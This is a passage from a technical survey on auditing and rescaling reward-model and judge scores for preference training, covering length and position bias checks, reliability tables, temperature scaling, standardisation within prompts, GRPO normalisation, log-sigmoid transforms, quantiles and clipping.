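| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The difference depends on whether the prompts are pooled as well as on the datasets. On the AlpacaEval responses alone, Fein and colleagues found a mean absolute correlation of 0.316 when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 when they analyzed each prompt separately. Pooling mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts, including the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores. If the responses to one prompt are all short and score about 0, and those to another are all long and score about 5, score and length will correlate strongly even if length has no effect on score within either prompt.

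DPO and margin matching compare responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters for them. The correlation of 0.293 reported by Huang and colleagues comes from pooled data and probably overstates how much length would distort such targets. For a fixed cutoff applied across prompts, the pooled correlation matters too. Low correlations within prompts don't prove that length is harmless, though, because the penalty on verbosity appears only when an answer is very verbose. The 64 mathematics solutions came from one model answering in its usual way and probably differed less in length than a solution and its verbose rewrite.

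*PIKA* (2025), a project that builds synthetic training data, used a reward model to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, the longest response won for 30.8% of the prompts, and the pooled correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems fair. But a choice that ignored length would have picked the longest response only about 20% of the time, so length, or something correlated with it, still affected the choice.

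A length bias does more harm when the responses differ more in length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes a task where reward models compare two scenarios of about 14 words each. Every model preferred the longer scenario, and each additional token raised the log-odds of choosing it by 0.07 to 0.14. At that rate, a scenario that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen 67% to 80% of the time if it were ten tokens longer. But the two scenarios hardly differed in length, so the estimated accuracy for scenarios of equal length was within three percentage points of the raw accuracy.

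### Whether length is a bias at all

None of these correlations shows that the scores are wrong. Huang and colleagues assume that the difference between the scores two responses deserve averages zero over a whole dataset, whatever the responses' lengths. Under this assumption, any tendency for scores to change with length is bias. If longer responses are better on average, the calibration counts part of their quality as bias and subtracts it.

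A longer response is sometimes better because it includes a step, a warning or an example that the user needs. Singhal and colleagues allowed that length could be legitimate to reward for this reason. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality that a judge perceives into two parts. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, which tends to grow with length. The experiments used responses written to different instructions, including one that asked for trivial and unrelated detail and another that asked for close attention to the question. Both parts influenced the verdicts of several judges, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On this view, a preference for long responses is partly a preference for information. But information mass includes trivial detail,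 so the result does not establish that the judges were rewarding what a user would want.

Attempts to remove the influence of length offer more direct evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports results from Bu and colleagues (2025) for two methods, one that balances the data by length and one that gives the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the correlation between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length matters and annotators favoured the longer response. The methods seem to have removed a real signal. But accuracy here means agreement with the annotators. If they choose long responses partly out of habit, a reward model that stops favouring length will lose accuracy by this measure even if its scores reflect quality better.

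Another experiment by Singhal and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They added training pairs in which the rejected response belonged to a different prompt, so the reward model had to learn to score relevance. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. On Stack and RLCD, the correlation fell by about a third with no loss of accuracy. Much of the original correlation therefore had not helped predict the original raters' choices, so it is hard to defend as a real preference.

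The same paper's best-known result is more ambiguous. The researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding responses only for being close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting models to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%, so the learned rewards achieved almost nothing beyond what the length reward did. But the annotators were themselves language models and may have favoured length. Training on the length reward must also have changed more than length, because simply picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

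Mathematics gives the clearest cases of length bias because a solution is right or wrong regardless of what annotators think. When verbosity alone decides whether a reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one, no argument about useful information can justify the score. Fein and colleagues used this standard rather than requiring that length have no effect at all. They acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

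The right length also depends on the prompt. A user who asks for a one-sentence definition doesn't need response D's 2,400 characters, while a user who asks for a full explanation may want more detail than A gives. If the teacher's scores reflect how useful the content is, they should change with the request, whereas a length bias should persist. To test this, one could add to the running example's prompt that the answer should be brief, then score A and D again. If D still leads by 1.6 points, the teacher is probably rewarding length for its own sake.

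A second comparison keeps the prompt and changes the response. Suppose an editor cuts D to 1,200 characters, the length of B, without dropping any of its points. If the score stays near 3.6, D scored well because of its points. If the score falls to about 2.7, the same as B's, most of D's advantage came from its length or from a style that the editor removed along with the extra words.

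## Checking the scores before using them

Cutting D to half its length shows whether the teacher rewarded length in that one case. Before training, a developer needs similar evidence about the whole set of scores. A useful audit has six checks, and only two need human raters.

The audit should use responses sampled from the student, because those are what the teacher will score. Gu and colleagues sampled theirs at a temperature of 0.8, high enough to give varied answers. Results from a public benchmark may not carry over to the student's responses. Huang and colleagues note that 60% of the pairs in RewardBench differ in length by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% in AlpacaEval, so the same reward bonus per character would distort the AlpacaEval comparisons more. For the first two checks, 300 prompts with four responses each are enough.

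### Spread, ties and outliers

The first check is to plot the scores, with one column of points per prompt. The next is to calculate the standard deviation within each prompt (0.73 in the running example) and the standard deviation of the prompt averages. A fixed cutoff is risky if the averages differ widely, and margin matching on the raw scores is risky if the spreads within prompts do. Four scores give only a rough estimate of one prompt's spread, with a standard error of about 40%. Pooling the variances of 300 prompts reduces the error in the typical spread to about 2%.

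The same data show what share of pairs are ties. The 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring responses are also worth reading, because an empty or endlessly repetitive response can receive an extreme score, which would strongly affect margin matching.

### Length within each prompt

To check whether scores track length, we can compute the rank correlation between the two for each prompt, from −1 to 1, and average the results, keeping their signs. The correlation is 1 in the running example, but with four responses this would happen by chance for one prompt in 24, so a single prompt is weak evidence. If score and length were unrelated, the average over 300 prompts would usually be within 0.07 of zero.

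Pooling all the responses before computing the correlation between length and score can reverse its sign. Suppose three answers to a request for a definition have 200, 300 and 400 characters and score 5, 4.5 and 4. Three answers to a request for an essay have 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 characters and score 8, 7.5 and 7. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, but over all six responses it is +0.88, because the essay prompt has both longer answers and higher scores.

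Subtracting each prompt's averages from its scores and lengths, then fitting a line through what remains, shows how many points length is worth. In the running example the slope is 0.92 points per 1,000 characters, which is large enough to matter when the whole range is 1.6 points. A plot shows whether a straight line fits well enough. Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models penalise only very verbose answers, and a line would miss that. Huang and colleagues needed only a few hundred scored responses to estimate a length effect well enough to correct it.

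### How often the longer response wins

The next figure is the share of pairs in which the teacher scores the longer response higher. The human raters' own share on the same pairs is a better benchmark for this than 50%, because humans do not choose the longer response exactly half the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model raters on multilingual data, found that the models chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words. Humans favoured longer answers slightly more than the models did. If the benchmark were 50%, a teacher that reproduced those humans' choices exactly would look biased towards longer responses.

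In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) show that how biased a model appears depends heavily on what its preferences are compared with. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as verbosity or list formatting, and then rewrite the result back, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the verbose version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists is much further from 50%, which would suggest a worse bias, but reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, fewer than for any other feature, because people liked the lists too.

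Reward models preferred flattering responses about as often as people did, but the two disagreed on 41% of the pairs. Similar overall rates can hide such disagreement, so the audit should record both how often each prefers the flattering response and how often they disagree on a pair.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found correlations below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller, at least under the one comparison instruction they used. But a correlation near zero would be a fault if the people who rated those pairs favoured longer answers.

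With 100 pairs, the raters' share is accurate only to within about 10 points at 95% confidence. If the teacher and raters disagree on 30% of pairs, 400 pairs are enough to estimate the difference between their shares to within about 5 points. Suppose the teacher's share is 64%. If the raters' share is 61%, the teacher needs little correction. If it is 50%, the teacher probably has a length bias. If it is 75%, a length penalty would widen the gap.

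### The gameability test

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, devised a test that needs no human raters. They asked the same model for normal answers, for answers as detailed as possible, and for answers as concise as possible without omitting necessary information. A judge based on GPT-4 compared each set with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions. They call a metric "length gameable" if asking for more detailed or more concise answers changes the win rate significantly.

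The baseline was one GPT-4 version's own normal answers, so that version's win rate with normal answers was 50% by construction. Its win rate fell to 22.9% with concise answers and rose to 64.3% with detailed ones. The standard deviation of the three rates, divided by their mean, is 38%. Huang and colleagues used a similar statistic when they found a strong length bias in eight of ten reward models. Models with higher values of their statistic tended to be less accurate on their 17 length-bias pairs (rank correlation −0.88), so the two tests largely agreed.

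The test can be applied to a teacher by having it score the student's normal, concise and detailed answers to the same prompts, with the normal answers as the baseline. With 200 prompts, each win rate is accurate to within about 7 points, which is enough to detect movements like those of GPT-4. A small student may ignore the instruction to change length, so the answer lengths should be checked first. Some movement in the win rates is legitimate, and reading a few dozen of the detailed answers helps show whether the extra text is useful. Rerunning the same prompts after a correction shows how much of the movement remains.

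### Predicted and observed agreement

If the training loss uses margins, their size also needs checking against held-out human preferences, meaning pairs that were not used to train the teacher. The pairs are sorted by margin and divided into groups of equal size. A reliability table then compares the average Bradley-Terry probability in each group with the share of pairs in which raters preferred the teacher's choice. The invented table below has 200 pairs per row.

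| Average margin | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 57% | 8 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 65% | 12 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 85% | 12 |

In the row with a margin of 2.0, the predicted agreement is σ(2.0), or 88%, but humans agree with the teacher in only 73% of the pairs, so the teacher is overconfident by 15 points. An agreement of 73% corresponds to a margin of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, which is half of what the teacher gave. The other rows also fit margins half as large, so dividing every score by two would correct the predictions in every row. Fitting a temperature means finding such a divisor from the data.

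The expected calibration error summarises the table in one number. If group b contains n_b of the N pairs, with predicted agreement p_b and observed agreement a_b, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |p_b − a_b|.

The calibration error here is the plain average of the five gaps, 10 points or 0.10. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) also reports an error of 0.10 for Qwen3.5-27B, its worst-calibrated judge, but that judge was overconfident by roughly 10 points in all ten groups.

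Small samples inflate the error because random gaps count as positive in either direction. Even a perfectly calibrated teacher would show an error of about 7 points with 20 pairs per row, and about 2 points with 200. Measuring the 73% to within 5 points takes about 300 pairs, so a table with five rows needs about 1,500. The same pairs can be used to compare longer-response shares.

A low calibration error does not show that a teacher's individual margins are right. Suppose raters are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, and the teacher predicts 75% agreement for all of them. Its calibration error is zero, although every margin is wrong. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that measures based on grouping can reward a model for always predicting the average. The paper also describes the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and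 outcome, which does penalize this. In the example, the constant prediction scores 0.188, while a teacher that predicted 100% for the unanimous pairs and 50% for the split ones would score 0.125 (lower is better).

One human label per pair is enough for the averages in the table. Checking whether individual margins are right takes several labels per pair, to show how raters split on each one, as *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues. A practical compromise is to collect ten labels on each of 50 to 100 pairs and look for pairs where raters disagreed but the teacher gave a large margin.

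A good leaderboard position cannot replace the table either. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy. They also proved that accurate probabilities for pairs do not guarantee accurate probabilities for whole rankings. A developer who trains on a Plackett-Luce distribution should therefore also check how often raters pick the response to which the teacher gives the highest probability of being best.

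### Swapping and repeating a judge's comparisons

A language model that compares two responses may favour one because of its position. Showing it every pair in both orders tests for this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran this test on 1,120 pairs. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

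The position a judge favours can change with the task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first response on 21 of 29 tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model favoured the second response on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. Of the 329 cases where the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, it chose the second response both times in 273 and the first both times in 27. The strength of the preference can also vary. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for one position was only 4 points from an even split on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations. On SummEval, it chose the second response both times in 794 of 908 conflicting cases, and the first in one. A published figure for a judge is therefore a poor substitute for a test on one's own task. Judging two hundred pairs in both orders will show how often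 each position wins, to within about 5 points.

Repeating the question in the same order measures random variation. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at a temperature of zero, with caching switched off so the service does not return a stored answer. Stable verdicts can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B reached 0.992 on their measure of repeatability, where 1 is perfect, yet it favored the answer in one position in 69% of its comparisons.

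Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models judge the same pairs of responses 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and it took 11 repetitions for a majority vote to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. These figures come from only 29 closely matched pairs, and some of the variation may be due to position, because Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials. The judges picked winners even though their average grades for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, the judge picked the response it had scored lower in 11.6% of decisive comparisons. A pipeline that uses both verdicts and grades should include a check that they agree.

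### From finding to action

Whether a developer needs to act on a finding depends on how the loss uses the scores. If the developer needs only the best and the worst response for DPO, and the checks have found little length bias, overconfidence is harmless. The developer can then skip the reliability table, the most demanding check, and use the scores as they are.

| Finding | Where it matters | Action |
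|---|---|---|
| Order is sound and length bias is small | Uses that need only the order | Leave the scores alone |
| Spread differs widely between prompts | Margin matching | Consider rescaling within each prompt |
| Many ties | All uses | Average the judge's grades by their probabilities, or drop tied pairs |
| A few extreme scores | Margin matching; choice of best and worst | Remove broken responses and cap the remaining margins |
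| Teacher favours longer responses more than raters do, and padding raises its scores | All uses | Correct for length |
| Teacher favours longer responses less than raters do | All uses | Add no length penalty; look for overcorrection |
| Agreement rises with the margin but stays below the prediction | Uses of margins or probabilities | Fit a temperature |
| Agreement is near 50% at every margin | All uses | Find another teacher; rescaling cannot help |
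| Verdicts change with the order | Judges that compare responses | Ask in both orders and average |
| Verdicts change on repetition | All judging models | Average several runs and treat unstable pairs as near-ties |

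## Putting scores on a common scale

When an audit shows that the spread of scores differs between prompts, or that margins overstate agreement, a developer can usually correct the scores with a one-line formula. The common formulas never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, so they leave any length bias in place.

In margin matching, a developer who tunes β for a single teacher gains nothing from adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores or multiplying every score in the dataset by one number. To affect the student in a way that tuning β cannot, a calibration method has to treat prompts differently or compress some margins more than others.

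### Subtracting a baseline

Centring subtracts a baseline b(x), which depends only on the prompt, from each score:

s(y) = r(y) − b(x).

The usual baseline is the mean score of the responses to that prompt. In the running example it is 2.925, so the scores of A, B, C and D become −0.925, −0.225, 0.475 and 0.675. All margins stay the same. If the student wrote the responses, a positive score now means the response is better than what the student typically writes for that prompt.

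*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a variant that subtracts the mean score of the other responses from each response's score. A then gets 2.0 − 3.233 = −1.233, which is 4/3 of its ordinary centred score. The same factor applies to B, C and D, so the two variants differ only by a constant factor as long as every prompt has the same number of responses.

The baseline can also be the score of a reference response. Early projects in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often shifted all of a reward model's scores by one constant so that human-written responses averaged zero. This sets the zero point for the whole dataset, but each prompt's scores can still have an arbitrary offset. Subtracting the score of a separate reference response for each prompt removes those offsets too.

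Centring reduces noise in reinforcement learning updates but does not change which student is optimal. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tried centring alone in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and found no change in performance. Centring is more useful before a nonlinear transformation of the scores, because the result of the transformation depends on where zero is.

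Subtracting the prompt's mean score is a mistake when absolute quality matters. A cutoff at zero would then discard some responses to a prompt where all four are excellent and keep some where all four are poor. Measuring scores against reference responses avoids this only if the references are about equally good on every prompt. The mean of four scores is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.36 points given the spread in the running example.

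### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standardising subtracts a mean m and divides by a standard deviation s:

z(y) = (r(y) − m) / s.

If s is computed from the whole dataset, all margins keep their relative sizes. This gives different teachers' scores similar units, which is useful before pooling them. It cannot help when the spread of one teacher's scores varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt.

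Computing the mean m and standard deviation s separately for each prompt gives all prompts the same spread. The next table shows the result for the running example and for a second prompt whose four responses have nearly tied scores. For the running example, s is 0.63 rather than the 0.73 used to estimate its spread, because the usual formula here divides by the number of responses instead of one fewer. The last column shows the scores after subtracting each prompt's own mean and dividing by a standard deviation pooled across both prompts, 0.45.

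| Response | Raw score | Standardised within the prompt | Prompt mean, pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | −1.47 | −2.08 |
| B | 2.70 | −0.36 | −0.51 |
| C | 3.40 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| D | 3.60 | 1.07 | 1.52 |
| Second prompt, 1 | 3.00 | −1.34 | −0.03 |
| Second prompt, 2 | 3.01 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| Second prompt, 3 | 3.02 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Second prompt, 4 | 3.03 | 1.34 | 0.03 |

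The best and worst responses to the second prompt differ by 0.03 points, which implies that raters would prefer the best one 50.7% of the time. Standardising the scores within the prompt raises the margin to 2.68 and the implied preference to 94%. The student's target margin for this near-tie is now larger than the 2.54 between D and A.

Standardising would have widened the gap in any other near-tie in the same way. With four responses, the standardised margin between best and worst is always between 2 and 2.83, whatever the raw scores were. The student therefore learns on every prompt that the best response beats the worst 88% to 94% of the time. With two responses, the margin is always 2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference, so the graded scores become win-or-loss labels again.

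The pooled version in the last column avoids this problem. Another remedy is to divide by the larger of s and a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.3, the running example does not change and the largest margin on the second prompt is 0.1. For a language model that grades responses, a sensible minimum is the standard deviation of its repeated grades for the same response. Adding a constant of 0.0001 to the denominator would prevent division by zero but do almost nothing to fix this problem.

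Standardising within each prompt is still reasonable when the spreads are arbitrary but the responses really differ, for example when different teachers graded different prompts. It works better with more responses per prompt, because any error in the estimate of s affects every margin.

### The dispute over the same division in GRPO

GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares responses within a group, also subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised the division for introducing a "question-level difficulty bias". When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the standard deviation is small on very easy and very hard questions, so dividing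 by it gives these questions more weight. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length, so this result does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the extra weight. If the student solves a question with probability p, then in large groups the division multiplies the value of a small improvement by

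1/√(p(1 − p)).

This weight is 2 for a question that the student solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Both methods have the same endpoint, solving every question, but they distribute effort differently on the way there. Extra weight on hard questions may be welcome, but it is harder to justify on questions that the student almost always solves.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested division by the standard deviation on mathematics problems, using models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and sampling eight responses per problem. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, and leaving out the division made training more stable and more effective. On hard problems, the rewards continued to vary, and leaving it out made little difference. The most robust version subtracted the group's mean and divided by the standard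 deviation of the whole batch, as in the last column of the table above.

Computing the mean over the whole batch as well can hurt training. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a model trained to expand search queries and documents. When the researchers standardised rewards over the batch, the advantages depended mostly on each query's difficulty, and the model learned almost nothing. Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplified sampling noise. Subtracting only the group's mean worked best, but the researchers then had to rescale the advantages to keep the many irrelevant documents from dominating.

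*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem in a method that estimates advantages with a second network. Subtracting the batch mean can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one, so training discourages a response it should encourage. When the researchers stopped normalising over the batch, training reward stayed about the same and validation accuracy improved.

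Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct errors in the group's mean either. Only groups containing both correct and incorrect responses contribute to training, which introduces a bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division rescales this bias without removing it.

These experiments mostly concern right-or-wrong rewards, which limit the harm from dividing by the standard deviation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that in a group of eight, the division can enlarge an advantage at most about threefold, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation occurs when one response's reward differs from the other seven. If all eight rewards are the same, the group contributes nothing. A teacher's graded scores have no such limit, and on the near-tied prompt above the division multiplies every difference by 89. Weng, Hu and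 colleagues trained on graded rewards between 0 and 1 and switched the division off (*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, 2026).

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every margin by one number T before converting it to a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / T).

Dividing the scores by T = 2, the value indicated by the earlier reliability table, reduces D's margin over A from 1.6 to 0.8 and the implied preference for D from 83% to 69%. The order of the responses and the ratios between margins do not change.

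One fits T by minimising the average of −log σ(margin/T) over held-out pairs labelled by raters, where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024), an econometrics paper that uses the technique, credits it to Guo and colleagues (2017) and reports that it is competitive with more complex methods on neural networks. *Know What You Don't Know* suggests choosing T to minimise the Brier score instead.

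Margin matching with one teacher and a tuned β does not need a fitted temperature. Fitting one is worth the labels it requires when the margins will be used as probabilities, for instance when the student is a reward model and others will apply the Bradley-Terry formula to its scores. It also helps when pooling teachers that are overconfident to different degrees, because each teacher can have its own temperature, T.

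One divisor may not suit every margin. In the earlier example where 10% of the labels were reversed, a margin of 1.6 should become 1.2, which requires a divisor between 1.3 and 1.4, while a margin of 5 should become 2.1, which requires a divisor above 2. A reliability table for the corrected margins will show this pattern.

Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative. As *Know What You Don't Know* explains, it fits a step function that never decreases, so that the average prediction within each step matches the observed frequency. For preferences, the data should include every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does when it measures calibration error, so that a margin of zero corresponds to 50%. The method needs more labelled pairs than temperature scaling, and it maps all margins within a step to the same value.

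The corrected probabilities can also conflict with each other when used as targets for margin matching. Suppose the regression turns D's margin of 0.9 over B into 0.4, B's margin of 0.7 over A into 0.4, and D's margin of 1.6 over A into 1.0. No student can match all three targets, because its margin for D over A must equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.8. Temperature scaling avoids such conflicts, as does any method that transforms each response's score before computing the margins.

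### The log-sigmoid of a centred score

Wang and colleagues transform scores in a way that shrinks the margins between good responses more than those between poor ones:

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − b(x)).

With a baseline of 2.7, the scores of A, B, C and D become −1.10, −0.69, −0.40 and −0.34. The gap between C and D shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, and the gap between A and B from 0.70 to 0.41. The transformed score rises point for point with the raw score far below the baseline and levels off towards zero above it.

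The formula follows from a definition of a good response as one that raters would prefer to a reference response with score b(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that y is good is σ(r(y) − b(x)). If the student should write what the reference model would write, on condition that the response is good, Bayes' rule makes its probability for y proportional to

π₀(y | x) · σ(r(y) − b(x)).

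A student trained to match margins has probabilities proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u(y)/β). If β = 1 and u(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is good, this distribution is the same as π₀ conditioned on the response being good.

Wang and colleagues compare raw and transformed scores using two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the second response's odds over the first by about 10, although a user would hardly notice the difference between them. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. A reward model probably cannot distinguish such responses reliably, so the large shift from raw scores would be based on noise.

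The choice of baseline affects how much the transformation shrinks the margin between two scores. With a baseline of 0, the margin between D and A in the running example shrinks from 1.6 to 0.1, so the student learns little from it. With a baseline of 10, the margin stays at 1.6 and the transformation has no effect. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the baseline at the 85th percentile of the scores, which they estimated from 64 sampled responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they used the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores without centring them gave worse results than no transformation.

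The main experiments used reinforcement learning with a 220-million-parameter reward model. Students trained on transformed scores won more comparisons than students trained on raw scores at every distance from the reference model, according to two separate judges. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward model rewarded. The gain seems to come from the reward's shape, so it should carry over to margin matching, but these experiments did not test that.

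The transformation can also combine scores from two teachers. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw centred scores have the same sum. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced response ranks higher. This assumes that, for a given response, raters' judgements of the two qualities are independent.

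*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a variant called *Preference As Reward*, which leaves out the logarithm and averages σ(r(y) − b) over several reference responses. The result lies between 0 and 1, which limits both very low and very high scores.

Both versions assume that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that the higher-scored response is preferred, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the teacher is overconfident, its scores should be divided by a fitted temperature T before the sigmoid is applied. Both versions shrink the differences between good and excellent responses, so neither suits a project whose student already writes good responses and needs to learn what makes one excellent.

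### Quantiles among the reference model's responses

Converting a response's score to a quantile replaces it with a rank among sampled responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) samples responses from the reference model and defines q(y) as the share of them that score no higher than y. A response that scores at least as high as 80% of the samples gets 0.8. Any increasing transformation of the raw scores leaves q(y) unchanged, so the teacher's zero point, unit and confidence no longer affect it.

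The original purpose of putting scores on a common scale was to train on single responses instead of pairs. In margin matching, r(y) − β·h(y) must be the same number for all responses to a prompt. That number is β log Z, where the normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's responses. Subtracting one response's value from another's cancels β log Z, but training on a single response requires an estimate of it. Sampling estimates it very poorly because a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

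Quantiles make Z easy to compute. By definition, 10% of the reference model's responses have a quantile below 0.1, 20% have one below 0.2, and so on. The quantiles are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, and the average becomes an integral with a known answer:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss for a single response is then

( q(y) − β log Z − β·h(y) )².

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training initially raises a response's probability only if it beats at least 77% of the reference model's responses. With β = 0.01, the threshold is 95%. Because quantiles have the same range everywhere, a value of β means the same thing in different domains. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the resulting student as approximating one that writes 1/β + 1 responses (11 when β = 0.1) and keeps the best.

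They compared the method with DPO, SimPO (the loss of Meng and colleagues) and REBEL, which matches margins by squared error. They trained 225 models per method and selected the best on validation data. The first four rows of the table show the length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's responses to a baseline's, adjusted statistically for length. The last row shows the average share of tests that the generated programs passed.

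| Student and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, programming problems | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

Quantile training came first or tied for first in every row and beat margin matching by 4 to 10 points. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the quantiles, because the method also trains on single responses. On Magpie-Air, the researchers used only one reference score per prompt, so every quantile was 0 or 1. The student learned only whether each response scored at least as high as one other response, so a precise ranking cannot explain the method's success there.

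More reference scores helped when the reference model had written the training responses, but helped little when a stronger model had, since most of the stronger model's responses scored higher than nearly all the reference samples. The precision needed depends on β. With 20 samples, a quantile of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09. With β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the student's target probability for the response by a factor of about 2.5.

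Quantiles discard the size of the differences between scores. If the four responses in the running example serve as their own reference samples, they get 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The four nearly tied responses to the second prompt get the same values, so quantiles exaggerate small differences just as standardising within a prompt does. Every response that beats all the samples gets 1, regardless of its margin. This becomes a problem once the student has improved far beyond the reference model, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model between rounds of training. Whole-number grades produce many ties, which make the quantiles uneven, so one then has to compute Z from the actual quantiles.

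### Clipping

Clipping limits a centred score s to a range from −c to c:

clip(s) = max(−c, min(c, s)).

Clipping preserves differences inside the range and removes those outside it. It is mainly used to keep a few extreme scores from dominating a squared error, but such scores can also distort other corrections. Suppose the student had written a fifth, broken response to the running example's prompt, and the teacher had given it −6. Standardising the five scores would shrink the margin between D and A from 2.54 to 0.44, because the broken response inflates the standard deviation. If the developer first clipped the −6 to 1.0, the margin would be 1.68. Clipping should therefore come before standardising, though removing the broken response would be better still.

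After temperature scaling, a margin cap of 3 means that the student is never trained to predict more than 95% agreement. Clipping scores is better than clipping margins, for the same reason that isotonic regression causes trouble. Capping margins at 1 would put D and C both exactly 1 ahead of A while D was still 0.2 ahead of C, and no set of scores can produce those margins.

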